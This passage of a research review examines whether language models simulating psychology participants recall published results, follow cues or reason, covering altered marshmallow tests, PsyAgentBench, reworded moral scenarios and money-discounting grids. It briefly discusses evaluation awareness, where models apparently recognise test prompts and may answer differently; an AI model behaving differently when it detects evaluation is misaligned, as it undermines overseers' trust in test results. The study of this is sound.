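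The seller's two offers are worth the same when the wait is four days, because 60 / (1 + 0.05 × 4) = 50. Shortening the wait to two days makes the $60 worth $54.55 today, so this seller should now wait, and a model that still takes the $50 is wrong. Changing the delay therefore tests the model only if the simulated person should switch offers as a result. Researchers rarely know the delay at which a given persona should switch, so they need to vary it in steps rather than once.

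A model may also treat the change as a typo. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that models scored far lower on subtly modified elementary school problems, often by more than half. To check whether the models were correcting supposed typos, the researchers also ran the problems with a note that the text contained no mistakes and an instruction to answer it literally. A study of simulated children could do the same, since a model might well read "two years" in a prompt about candy as a typo for "two hours".

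The most drastic change is to remove the task instructions, as critics did with Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. If the model still gives the same answer, that answer cannot depend on the instructions.

### What a changed answer can mean

If the model's answer changes when the experiment is changed, that rules out only verbatim recall, in which the model repeats the published result regardless of the prompt. The model could still be following a script, using general knowledge or responding to cues. It may also have changed its assumptions about details that aren't in the prompt.

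In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a shopper who sees a product at a certain price, and asked it to fill in what the shopper had paid last time. The higher the current price, the higher the past price the model filled in. In an experiment with people, random assignment prevents this, because the price on the screen cannot change what someone has already paid. As the price increased, the simulated shoppers' purchases across 40 products first rose and then fell, whereas those of about 1,000 real participants fell.

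Changing the delay can probably cause the same problem. A prompt that offers candy in two years instead of two hours may also change what the model infers about the adult making the offer, such as whether the adult is joking. The model's answer would then reflect both the delay and that inference, so the researcher could not estimate a discount rate from it.

### What a failure can mean

A model that does badly on a changed task may have relied on recall, or may be unable to do the new task. Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret such failures on letter-string analogies, where the model continues a pattern of letters. Critics scrambled the alphabet, found that models did badly, and doubted that the models could reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* with evidence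 that models can solve the scrambled versions too.

Models often fail only partially when a task is changed. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered the usual assumptions of 11 tasks and found that performance fell consistently but stayed well above zero. They concluded that models have some abstract skill but also rely on narrow procedures that do not transfer. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, models that scored higher on the original problems also tended to score higher on the modified ones (correlation about 0.72), so general ability explains part of that result too.

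Testing people on the same material can show whether the change made the task harder. Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to 100 adults, who got 50.5 percent of the originals right and 80.5 percent of the altered ones. The altered riddles were easier for people, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' failures. Schröder and colleagues also tested both people and models on their reworded moral scenarios.

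### PsyAgentBench

Bose applied these ideas to classic psychology experiments in PsyAgentBench, a collection of tests from September 2026. Each experiment comes in four versions. The prompt either names the experiment, for example by telling the model it is taking part in a replication of Asch's conformity study, or presents the same task as a routine exercise. The content is either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure.

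Bose tested each of the four versions with no persona, an agreeable persona and a skeptical persona, and ran every combination with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items. The published data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments, two of which did not work properly when the participants were models. The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona in four of the other five experiments.

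| Effect measured | Not named, textbook | Not named, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: share of answers that follow a wrong majority | 0 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.392 | about 0.37 |
| Framing: shift toward the safe option when outcomes are gains | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.787 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost: extra willingness to continue after earlier spending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0.35 |
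| Anchoring: pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate | 0 | 0.951 | 0 | 1.010 | about 0.49 |

In the conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority unless the prompt named the experiment. With the experiment named, the model conformed in 83.3 percent of trials with the textbook lines. In its conforming answers, it stated the correct line and then went with the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. People conform only about 37 percent of the time, so obedience to a cue fits the model's behavior better than recall of the published statistic. The model could obey the cue without recognizing Asch's study, because the words "conformity experiment" may work as an instruction to conform.

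When invented symbols replaced the lines, conformity in the named version fell to 39.2 percent, almost exactly the human rate. Given the other three results, this match looks like a coincidence, but a researcher who had run only this version could have reported an excellent replication.

Even for one experiment, the right explanation may also differ between models. Naming the experiment had no real effect on two Llama models unless they were also given a persona. With the agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B's conformity almost disappeared on the invented symbols, as expected if it was recalling the experiment, but gpt-oss-120B's fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 percent.

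The framing effect also appeared only with the name. Without it, gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the safe option. With it, on the textbook story, the model chose the safe option 99.4 percent of the time when the outcomes were gains and 37.5 percent when they were losses. The effect was larger on the invented story, which is consistent with the model following a script, but Bose notes that it could also arise from the model responding to the knowledge that it was being tested.

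The sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, did not appear in any version. The experiment is famous and the prompt named it, so its presence in training text and an obvious cue are not enough to produce a human-looking answer. But the prompts also described continuing as having poor prospects and stopping as more cost-effective. This made the right choice so clear that the absence of the effect may be due more to the prompts than to the model.

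Replacing familiar content with invented content can also remove the knowledge a model needs to answer, as happened in a test of anchoring. On real facts, gpt-oss-120B gave the answer it knew and ignored the arbitrary number in the prompt. When the quantities were invented, it more or less repeated the number. This was arguably rational, since the number was the only information in the prompt, so the result may not show a bias that appears only on unfamiliar material.

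In the fifth experiment, the model had to divide points between two groups formed on a trivial basis, and it sometimes refused. On the named textbook version, it refused 23.8 percent of the time without a persona and about 2 percent with either persona. Comparing the remaining answers could mislead, because refusals removed many more answers without a persona than with one. Bose at first counted these refusals as unreadable answers because of a mismatch in the type of apostrophe.

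The personas also distorted some results. In an experiment on returning favors, the agreeable persona always helped and the skeptical one almost never did, whether or not anyone had done them a favor first. The skeptical persona also reversed the framing effect. The persona descriptions contain phrases such as "comfortable disagreeing with others", which is close to an instruction not to conform. Bose therefore treats these results as effects of particular sentences and does not claim that the model was simulating a personality.

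The 41,904 trials also provide limited support for general conclusions. Four of the five main experiments used only gpt-oss-120B. Each experiment had one textbook scenario and one invented scenario, so thousands of repetitions measure the model's response to those two scenarios precisely but don't show how it responds to others. Bose did not use wrong labels, such as calling a conformity task an anchoring study, to test whether a model follows the label or recognizes the task. None of the experiments involved a choice between an earlier and a later reward.

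### The effect of naming an experiment

A name in the prompt can make a model's answers more or less like people's. When Jiang and colleagues gave models hints, such as the name of the fallacy in a question, the models became more accurate and thus less like people who commit the fallacy. In Bose's conformity and framing experiments, naming made gpt-oss-120B show the human effect. The results probably differ because the prompts gave the models different roles. A model asked for the correct answer can treat the name of a fallacy as a warning, while a model cast as a participant can treat it as a description of what participants do.

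A model may still recognize a test when the prompt leaves out its name. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models while they processed prompts from evaluations and from ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple classifier could use this activity to pick out the evaluation prompt more than 70 percent of the time in every model. The study concerned evaluations in general, not psychology experiments, and a difference in internal activity may not affect the answer. But an unnamed marshmallow test is easy to recognize, since few other situations involve a child, a marshmallow and a 15-minute wait.

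Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model more about the experiment. Their revised prompt explained that the price had been drawn at random and that the customer saw only one price, and it asked the model to predict the customer's choice. This reduced the prediction error by between 1 and more than 60 percent, depending on the model. The recommendation suits a researcher who wants accurate predictions, but for one who wants to know where the answers come from, describing the design adds another cue that the model could be responding to. To keep the two aims apart, a researcher can test one prompt that explains the random assignment without naming a famous study, and another that only names the study.

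### Applying the design to a waiting task

The four versions in PsyAgentBench would be easy to adapt to the marshmallow test. The named prompt would tell the model that it is a child in a replication of the marshmallow test, and the unnamed prompt would describe an ordinary afternoon. The textbook content would be one marshmallow now or two in 15 minutes. The invented content might be one ride on a garden railway now, or two after the driver has spent 15 minutes oiling the engine. This arrangement is unusual, but the rewards are familiar, which avoids the problem Bose had with anchoring.

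Every version should include waits of one minute, 15 minutes, two hours, two days and two months, plus a control in which the child can have either one ride or two rides immediately. A model that does not choose two rides in the control has failed for some reason other than impatience. If the design used the marshmallow story, ten invented stories instead of one, both kinds of prompt and all five waits, it would have 110 prompts. Fifty answers to each would make 5,500, about an eighth of the number in PsyAgentBench.

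The persona should give the child's age and avoid words like "patient", which would dictate the answer. The age matters because GPT-4's simulated four- and five-year-olds all waited, so a name could not make more of them wait. The researcher could use a short trial run to find an age at which the simulated child waits about half the time. The researcher could then give the same simulated child two versions of the offer and count switches in each direction, as Jiang and colleagues did with Linda and Bob.

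If the model recalls published results, the published pattern should appear with marshmallows but not with the railway, and changing the marshmallow wait should make little difference. If the model follows a script, the pattern should also appear with the railway, become stronger when the prompt names the test, and change little with the length of the wait. If the model applies general knowledge, fewer children should wait as the delay grows, and the drop should be similar in all four versions.

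To check whether the model follows cues in the prompt, a researcher needs the wrong-label test. The researcher could present the same offer in two prompts, each naming the same invented study. One prompt would say the study is famous for showing that small children nearly always wait, and the other that it is famous for showing that they almost never do. If the answers follow the description, the model is taking its choice from the label. If the answers are the same under both descriptions, and the model still chooses to wait less often as the delay grows, the label is an unlikely source. That result would still fit both general knowledge and a faithful simulation of children, and only data on how many real children wait at each delay can distinguish the two.

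## What human evidence is needed to judge the answers?

A simulated participant's answer can change sensibly when an experiment changes and still differ from what people do. In August 2025, Schröder and colleagues asked people and models to rate behavior from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). People gave an average rating of −3.35 to someone who leaves their children alone in a car for two hours on a hot day. When the researchers replaced "two hours" with "two seconds", the human rating rose to −1.87. GPT-4o-mini's rating changed too little, from −3.90 to −3.65. But a model that answered zero, reasoning that two seconds can hardly hurt anyone, would have been slightly further from the human rating (1.87 points away, compared with 1.78).

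Researchers can detect an error like that only with data from people who faced the same change. Coletta and colleagues compared Janice with the nursery-school children of 1970, who faced none of the four changed offers. When no such data exist, researchers can check whether the model's answers change in a well-supported direction. For example, several studies found that children wait less after an adult breaks a promise. This check can detect answers that change in the wrong direction, but not answers that change far too much in the right one.

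### Thirty moral scenarios, reworded

Schröder and colleagues start from generalization theory, which studies when a machine learning model's success on some inputs carries over to others. The theory's standard guarantees cover new inputs from the same source as the old ones, so they argue that it gives no reason to expect a model that does well on one benchmark to do well on inputs that differ from it. Many different rules could produce humanlike ratings for 30 familiar scenarios but give different ratings for the next one.

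A model may still succeed without a guarantee, and a psychologist who tests a theory on 30 scenarios faces a similar gap. But we need data to determine how far a model's success extends, because experience with people is a poor guide. Hullman and colleagues point out that we would expect someone who can define a metaphor to recognize one in a text, whereas models frequently pass one test of a concept and fail another.

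Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's moral ratings closely matched people's. Schröder and colleagues changed a few letters or words in each of 30 scenarios, so that the text stayed similar but the meaning changed. They recruited 400 Americans online, kept the 374 who passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each person to the original or the reworded scenarios. Four models rated both sets ten times. People and models received the same warning that strange wordings were not errors, which should have made the models less likely to treat a change as a typo.

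The first two columns of figures below give each model's correlation with people, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly. The third gives the correlation between a rater's own ratings of the original and reworded scenarios, and the last gives the average size of the change in rating.

| Rater | With people, original | With people, reworded | Own original with own reworded | Average change |
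|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

All four models matched people's ratings almost perfectly on the original scenarios but much less well on the reworded ones. Their ratings of the reworded scenarios were closer to people's ratings of the originals than to people's ratings of the reworded versions. The correlations with people's ratings of the originals ranged from 0.82 for Llama to 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini. For example, people rated rescuing an injured kitten from a tree 3.05 and rescuing a tree from an injured kitten 0.80, while GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.78 and 3.61.

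Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalize based on similar wording rather than similar meaning. This differs from recalling a published study, since a model could rate any sentence containing "rescued", "kitten" and "tree" favorably even if its training text included no rating of that sentence. The two faults are hard to separate here because the original scenarios may also have been in the training text.

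Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on psychology experiments. Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed more with the new wordings than the GPT models' did, but only a little over half as much as people's. For each of the two models, the correlation between original and reworded ratings did not differ significantly from the human figure of 0.54 after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 30 scenarios, that is weak evidence of a match. In a second test, separate lines relating original to reworded ratings for people and the model fitted significantly better than a single shared line, both for Llama (p = 0.007) and for Centaur (p = 0.003).

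Centaur's extra training therefore made almost no difference on this material. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a related weakness in Centaur, which predicted people's choices well on tasks from its training but struggled to reproduce human-like behavior when it had to generate the choices itself. Researchers therefore still need to compare simulated participants with real ones, even when a model's prediction score is good.

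Schröder and colleagues found that language models can agree almost perfectly with people on familiar items but poorly on changed ones, which they could discover only by having people rate the reworded items too. These results support a narrower conclusion than their recommendation that psychologists stop using language models as participants. They chose small edits that reverse or remove a sentence's meaning, which is about the hardest kind of rewording for a model that relies on surface text. Changing a 15-minute wait to two hours may reduce agreement less. The four models they tested are also old by the standards of late 2026.

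### Agreement about the effect and about its size

Correlation is a forgiving measure. If a model doubled every human rating, the correlation would still be 1. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, therefore score simulations twice, once on whether an effect exists and once on how large it is. In its simplest form, the first score is:

agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

Here h is the probability, given the human data, that people show the effect, and m is the corresponding probability for the simulated participants, both starting from even odds. If h is 0.95, a model with m = 0.95 scores 0.905 and a model with m = 0.05 scores 0.095. If the human data are inconclusive, so that h is 0.5, every model scores 0.5 and the score can't be used to distinguish good simulations from bad ones.

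Liu and colleagues tested ten models with four ways of setting up the simulated participant. Agreement with people was limited and inconsistent, and larger models did not reliably do better. The simulated answers tended to cluster at two extremes, while people's answers clustered around one value. All 12 studies they used are classics, chosen because independent replications had confirmed the effects. The human evidence is therefore solid, but the models had likely read the results. Experiments with the strongest human evidence tend to have this problem, which makes them the least useful for telling whether a model that matches people is reasoning or recalling.

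### Marshmallow tests that researchers changed for children

To study waiting, psychologists have already run many altered marshmallow tests on real children, and they have described several in enough detail to serve as benchmarks.

*Rational snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013) varied how much reason 28 children, aged three and a half to almost six, had to trust an adult. Before the marshmallow test, each child did an art project. The researcher offered a jar of worn crayons, promised better supplies if the child waited, and left for two and a half minutes. She later offered a small sticker and made a similar promise. Every child waited both times because the jar was very hard to open and the sticker was glued inside its packet. The researcher returned with what she had promised for 14 of the children, but for the other 14 she came back empty-handed, apologized and said she had made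 a mistake.

Each child could then have one marshmallow right away, or two if they waited. Children with the reliable adult waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and nine of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. Children with the unreliable adult waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and one of the 14 lasted the full time. The groups showed no systematic difference in smiling, fidgeting or apparent contentment, which counts against the idea that the disappointed children waited less because they were in a worse mood.

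Kidd and colleagues interpret early eating as a reasonable response to doubt, and the discounting formula shows why. Suppose a child values both marshmallows equally, keeps the first one whatever happens, and thinks the second will arrive with probability p. Waiting is worth (1 + p) / (1 + kD), compared with 1 for eating now, so the child should wait only if p is greater than kD. With k = 0.04 per minute and a 15-minute delay, kD is 0.6. A child who thinks the promise is 90 percent reliable should wait, and an equally patient child who thinks it is 30 percent reliable should eat. Anyone estimating k from choices alone would therefore mistake distrust for impatience, both in real children and in simulated children whose prompts don't include whether the adult keeps promises.

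*Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* also supports the direction of this effect. The average wait fell from 734 seconds to 535 after broken commitments with bad outcomes, and to 394 after those with good outcomes. The size of the effect is much less certain. In Kidd and colleagues' data, the share of children who lasted 15 minutes differed by 57 percentage points between groups, but with 14 children per group, the 95 percent interval runs from about 22 to 77. A model would be compatible with this result whether the share of its simulated children who lasted 15 minutes dropped from 60 percent to 35 or from 90 percent to 15.

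Yanaoka, Michaelson and Guild (2022) varied the reward in *Cultures Crossing*. They offered 80 four- and five-year-olds from the Kyoto and Osaka area and 58 from around Boulder, Colorado, either marshmallows or small wrapped gifts, without telling them what the gifts were. Japanese children are used to waiting until everyone has been served before they eat, and American children are used to waiting to open presents. The researchers predicted in advance that each group would be more patient with the reward it was used to waiting for.

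Japanese children waited a median of 15 minutes for the marshmallow and 4.62 minutes for the gift. American children waited a median of 3.66 minutes for the marshmallow and 14.54 minutes for the gift. The reversal between countries was clear (p = 0.002), although the difference among the American children alone only just reached significance (p = 0.049). Japanese children whose parents reported stronger habits of waiting to eat also waited longer for food, but not significantly longer for gifts.

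This would be an unusually good test of a language model. A model that had learned only the stereotype of the disciplined Japanese child would predict that the child waits longer for both rewards, and would be badly wrong about the gift. Researchers should be cautious about extending the result to all of East Asia, though, because a persona of "an East Asian child" has no single human benchmark. *Bilingual and Bicultural* found that children in the United States waited longer than children in Korea, after accounting for age and verbal ability, even though Korean custom also calls for waiting at meals. The paper's speculative explanation is that offering a choice, with no elder at the table, did not bring the custom to mind.

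Two studies from China varied who would find out how long a child had waited. In *Delay of Gratification as Reputation Management*, Fengling Ma, Gail Heyman and colleagues tested 273 children aged three and four. Some were told that their teacher would find out how long they had waited, some that a classmate would, and the rest received the standard instructions. Children waited longer if a classmate would find out, and longest if the teacher would, though nobody had told them that waiting was good. Kiderra, in an account for the University of California, reports that telling children their teacher would find out nearly doubled their wait.

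The Association for Psychological Science's *Children Motivated to Earn Social Approval Over Treats, Study Suggests* describes a 2023 follow-up with 210 preschoolers. A box on a timer released the extra reward after 15 minutes, so no adult had to return. When children believed they could leave without the researcher knowing, 10 percent waited for a second sticker and 33 percent waited when the box held three. When they had to ring a bell to leave, 40 percent waited for a second sticker. With cookies, the corresponding figures were 10, 13 and 43 percent.

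The cookie figures are a problem for any simulation that works from general principles. Tripling the extra reward should attract more children, but it barely did among those offered cookies. A model that raised the share from 10 percent to 40 percent would be reasoning sensibly from the scenario but would misrepresent the children. The follow-up also complicates the original test, because the children in 1970 had to ring a bell to summon the experimenter when they gave up, so a simulation has to account for the embarrassment of ringing it.

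### Turning the children's results into a benchmark

A researcher could turn each of these studies into a pair of prompts that differ only in the feature the psychologists changed. It is fairest to compare how much the share who wait changes in the simulation with how much it changed in the original study. The simulated share may be too high overall and still fall about as much after a broken promise as it does among children, so a researcher would want to know both the overall share and the change.

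Some of the changes are harder to describe in a prompt than to stage with children. The children in Kidd and colleagues' study lived through two disappointments over several minutes and drew their own conclusions. In a prompt, the same events fill two sentences just before the question, and a model may treat them as a strong hint about the expected answer. Researchers could mix the broken promises with other events of the afternoon, and include a version in which the adult fails at something unrelated to promises, such as drawing a cat. If the simulated child also stops waiting after the bad drawing, the model is probably reacting to any sign of trouble.

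Comparing only the directions of effects would make small human samples easier to use, but it would also make the test easy to pass. Psychologists usually test changes whose effects they have already predicted, so a model with ordinary common sense will get most directions right. The most informative variants are those where common sense or stereotype leads to the wrong prediction, like the one with the Japanese children and the gifts. Mischel and Ebbesen's result, which reversed their prediction, was of this kind. But a surprising result from a single small study is also more likely to be a fluke, so a researcher should repeat it with new children before counting a model wrong for not matching it.

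The repeat experiments would need more children than most of the originals had. If about half of the children wait, estimating the effect of a change to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 192 children in each group. With 30 in each group, the margin of error is about 25 points, which is small enough to catch a large error but too big to choose between two reasonable simulations.

### Famous, obscure and newly run variants

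All of these children's studies are published, so a model may have been trained on them too. But they are less famous than the original, and fame seems to affect how well models recall papers. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how accurately a model reproduced papers' bibliographic records. Accuracy was about 72 percent higher for papers with more than the median of 818 citations than for the rest, and it leveled off at around 1,100 citations, where the model seemed to be reproducing memorized records. The comparison covers details such as titles and authors, not the papers' findings.

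*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences using large language models* (2026) includes a memory check in which Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers. When asked for the size of each paper's main effect, it didn't come within 0.20 standard deviations of the published figure for any of those 14. Recall of exact numbers from ordinary papers therefore looks rare. The check doesn't show whether the model remembered the direction of the effects, which may be all it needs to simulate a child.

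These differences in fame allow a graded test of recall using three sets of variations on the waiting experiment. The first set would contain famous variations, such as hiding the snacks. The second would contain published but obscure ones, such as *Does promising facilitate children’s delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, in which five- and six-year-olds waited longer when a partner promised to wait than when the partner sounded unsure. For the third, the researcher would test new children and keep the results private until the model had answered.

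Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misjudges the effect of a change by an average of 5 percentage points for the famous variants, 15 for the obscure ones and 25 for the new ones. Recall would produce this pattern. An error of about 15 points in every set would suggest that the model relies on something it can apply equally well to any variant, whether a script or general knowledge. The simulation would not be very accurate, but its errors on published studies would be a fair guide to its errors on new ones. If accuracy dropped sharply only for the new variants, that would suggest that even obscure papers had leaked into the answers. *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions* (2024) may show such a drop. A version of GPT-3.5 predicted the direction of 79 percent of effects in the study's baseline data but 55 percent in 12 unpublished experiments.

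The gradient could also arise because famous findings are often large and simple, which may make the famous variants easier to predict. To check, the researcher could ask adults who don't know the research, perhaps parents of young children, to predict the same results. If their errors are similar in all three sets while the model's errors grow, difficulty is an unlikely explanation. Wording is another possible cause, because a new variant may differ from the famous one in wording as well as fame. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares versions of its scenarios by the words they share and by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The researcher could use both measures to keep the three sets about equally similar to the text of the classic marshmallow test.

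Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of which texts a model was trained on. Press articles explain the findings of the two Chinese studies in plain language, and a model may have learned more from those articles than from the papers. Asking the model about each study in a separate conversation would help, although a text can influence a model's answers even if the model cannot name it.

No published study appears to have given language models these children's variants, or to have compared famous, obscure and new versions of a waiting task. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* cites Kidd and colleagues, but it varies the simulated person's age, craving for sweets and view of other participants, not the adult's reliability. Bose comes closer in design, but took the human figures from the original studies or later reviews and did not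 test people on the invented versions. Without that test, there is no way to tell whether people would have shown a larger framing effect on the invented story, as gpt-oss-120B did.

A first attempt would cost little. Yanaoka and colleagues' experiment has four conditions and publicly available waiting times for 138 children, and its results include a reversal that a model relying on a stereotype about patient children would miss. A researcher could test a current model on the four conditions in an afternoon, then spend most of the money on a fifth condition, with a reward that neither group of children has learned to wait for.

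## Do models discount delayed money as people do?

Several groups have tested language models on choices between sums of money rather than treats. Economists and psychologists have studied these choices in people for decades, so a researcher can compare a model's discount rate with published human rates.

### Measuring a discount rate with a grid of offers

Every offer of a smaller sum now or a larger one later has a break-even rate, the value of k at which both are worth the same. Under the hyperbolic formula it is:

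k = (L / S − 1) / D

L is the larger sum, S the smaller and D the delay in days. For the bicycle seller's choice between $50 today and $60 in ten days, the break-even rate is 0.02, so a seller who takes the $50 must have a k above 0.02. If the same seller would rather have $85 in seven days than $31 today, a choice with a break-even rate of 0.249, k must be between 0.02 and 0.249. More offers narrow the range.

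Researchers usually arrange the offers in a grid, with amounts along one side and delays along the other. For each delay, they look for the amount at which the answers switch from taking the money now to waiting. If the answers vary, they use the amount at which the model waits half the time. They can also use the grid to check consistency, since a model should never wait less often when the later reward is bigger or more often when the delay is longer. A model that often breaks these rules has no stable discount rate to measure.

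A grid of choices is harder to answer from memory than the marshmallow test, which has a single famous offer and moral. Studies of discounting mostly publish a fitted rate or curve, and rarely report what share of people would take $100 now over $137 in six months. A model that remembered the published rate would still have to apply it to each new pair of amounts, which counts as reasoning from the scenario. Script knowledge is easier to apply to new amounts. A model that had learned only that people want their money now could take the smaller sum every time, but the grid would then show no point at which it switched to the larger one.

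### The first grids, 2023 to early 2025

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to assume they were survey participants paid in tokens. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number one to 36 months after that. The larger number depended on which of nine delays and seven annual interest rates, from 5 to 200 percent, applied. At 50 percent, for example, the models could get 1,500 tokens by waiting a further 12 months. Neither option was immediate, which kept present bias out of the measurement. Goli and Singh tested every combination of delay and interest rate in 22 languages, collecting 100 answers per combination from GPT-3.5 and ten from GPT-4.

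GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22 percent of the time, and the interest rate made almost no difference. When both rewards came at the same time, the model did respond to the amounts. Goli and Singh conclude that it ranked the offers by date first and amount second. No discount rate can describe such a ranking, because no premium is large enough to make up for a delay.

GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but it chose to wait even less often, 16 percent of the time. When the offers were in English and US dollars, its answers implied a discount rate of about 119 percent a year, which makes $100 a year later worth about $46 now. Goli and Singh compare this with rates of 4 to 30 percent in earlier studies of people, which make the $100 worth between $77 and $96. When GPT-4 had to explain its decision first, it chose to wait 34.5 percent of the time, but the implied rate was still above 100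 percent in many languages.

One pattern in GPT-4's results across languages matches published research, which reports that people are more patient if their language, like German or Mandarin, doesn't require a future tense. GPT-4's estimated discount rate was lower in such languages, at 172 to 195 percent, than in the others, at 195 to 221 percent. GPT-4 probably wasn't recalling that research, since the prompts never mentioned grammar. It may have picked up real differences in what people write, or it may handle some languages better than others. Individual languages differed much more than the two groups did. GPT-4 chose to wait 29 percent of the time in Malay and 5 percent in Russian.

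In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) also found models less patient than people. They followed the design of a 1991 experiment that offered a choice between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. Before fitting a curve, they required a model to prefer some money to none and to value the $1,000 less as the delay grew. Three of the nine models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and all three discounted more steeply than people. The other six models' failures are evidence against recall in those models, because a model that reproduced the published human curve would have passed.

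In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) measured the shape of models' discount curves. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months, then worked out the break-even amount for each delay. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, but an exponential curve did not. For larger models, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential curve fitted worse.

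People also discount roughly hyperbolically, so larger models may have absorbed a human trait. But they could also be calculating simple interest. Someone who wants 10 percent simple interest for each year of waiting would accept $1,100 after one year or $1,500 after five in place of $1,000 now, which exactly matches the hyperbolic formula with a k of 0.1 per year. A model that uses simple interest would therefore produce a perfect hyperbola without imitating people. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded models whose answers formed no consistent curve, so the trend describes only models with consistent answers. And since one option was always immediate, they could not observe whether a model reverses its preference when both rewards are delayed.

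### Newer models and the rate of interest

Most models tested since 2025 have been patient, and some of their answers look like interest calculations. In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4.5, o1 and DeepSeek R1, what sum in one year would be as attractive as $100 now, and what sum in ten years. They asked for each model's own preference and told it that no calculation was needed. They then took the median of each model's 100 answers and compared it with survey data from 53 nations.

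The seven models' median answer was $105 for one year and $259 for ten. In the pooled data, where the nations far outnumber the models, the medians were $200 and $1,000. The models seem to have calculated interest. Erdem and Ashok don't mention it, but $259 is what $100 becomes after ten years at 10 percent compound interest. The highest ten-year answer from any model, $310, is within a dollar of the result at 12 percent, and the lowest, $150, matches 5 percent simple interest.

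Erdem and Ashok conclude that the models lack reasoning skills. They fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula and report a δ above 1 for four models, which would mean that money becomes more valuable the longer it is delayed. This seems inconsistent with their own data. In their formula, δ is the ninth root of the ratio of the one-year answer to the ten-year answer. No model's one-year median was above $110 and no ten-year median was below $150, so δ should be below 1 for all seven models. They also report a β of 1.13 for Gemini, the opposite of present bias. Answers of $100 after one year and $310 after ten would produce that value, so it may only reflect a one-year answer from Gemini that included no interest.

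Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025 on a much finer grid of offers. Each model chose, on behalf of a user, between $100 right now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers made each of the 240 offers 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half the repetitions, and found the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. Fourteen of the rates were between 3.8 and 7.5 percent, and those for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were slightly above 11 percent.

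These rates seem to describe stable behavior, since giving the user one of 36 names did not change them significantly. In a separate test, the prompt stated the interest rate that the user wanted the model to apply, and each of the 15 models tested chose correctly at least 94 percent of the time. Poor arithmetic therefore does not explain why the models' rates failed to match the human figures.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found much less orderly choices than EconEvals did. For most models, including several that reason before they answer, the fitted probability of waiting did not rise with the extra money on offer and fall with the delay, as any theory of discounting requires. Reporting a single fitted k can hide this, because a k can be fitted even to choices that no k describes. The prompts may explain part of the difference between the studies. EconEvals made the models think through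 the decision and always offered a round $100 now, while *Sparks of Rationality* demanded a choice of one option and used later rewards of around $25, $55 or $85.

### The Kirby questionnaire and a simulated heroin user

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, asked a model to play a particular person, which none of the 2025 studies above did. They used a questionnaire that Kirby and colleagues had developed to measure discounting in heroin users. It consists of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum after some days or months. To score it, a researcher tries a series of values of k, counts how many of the 27 answers each one predicts, and keeps the one that predicts the most.

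Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with two personas. One was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The other was based on the typical patient in Kirby's study, a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years and was in outpatient treatment. The models answered with a single word, "now" or "later".

| Respondent | k per day | Value today of $100 in 100 days |
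|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary adult | 0.0025 | $80 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | $71 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary adult | 0.0016 | $86 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | $80 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $86 |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | $43 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $29 |

Both simulated heroin users were more patient than the real people who did not use drugs. The heroin-user persona did raise k, as expected, by a factor of about 1.6, compared with a factor of about 1.9 between the two human groups. With only 27 items, a few changed answers could produce a shift of that size. A model could also have learned from ordinary writing about addiction, without Kirby's study, that heroin users are more impulsive.

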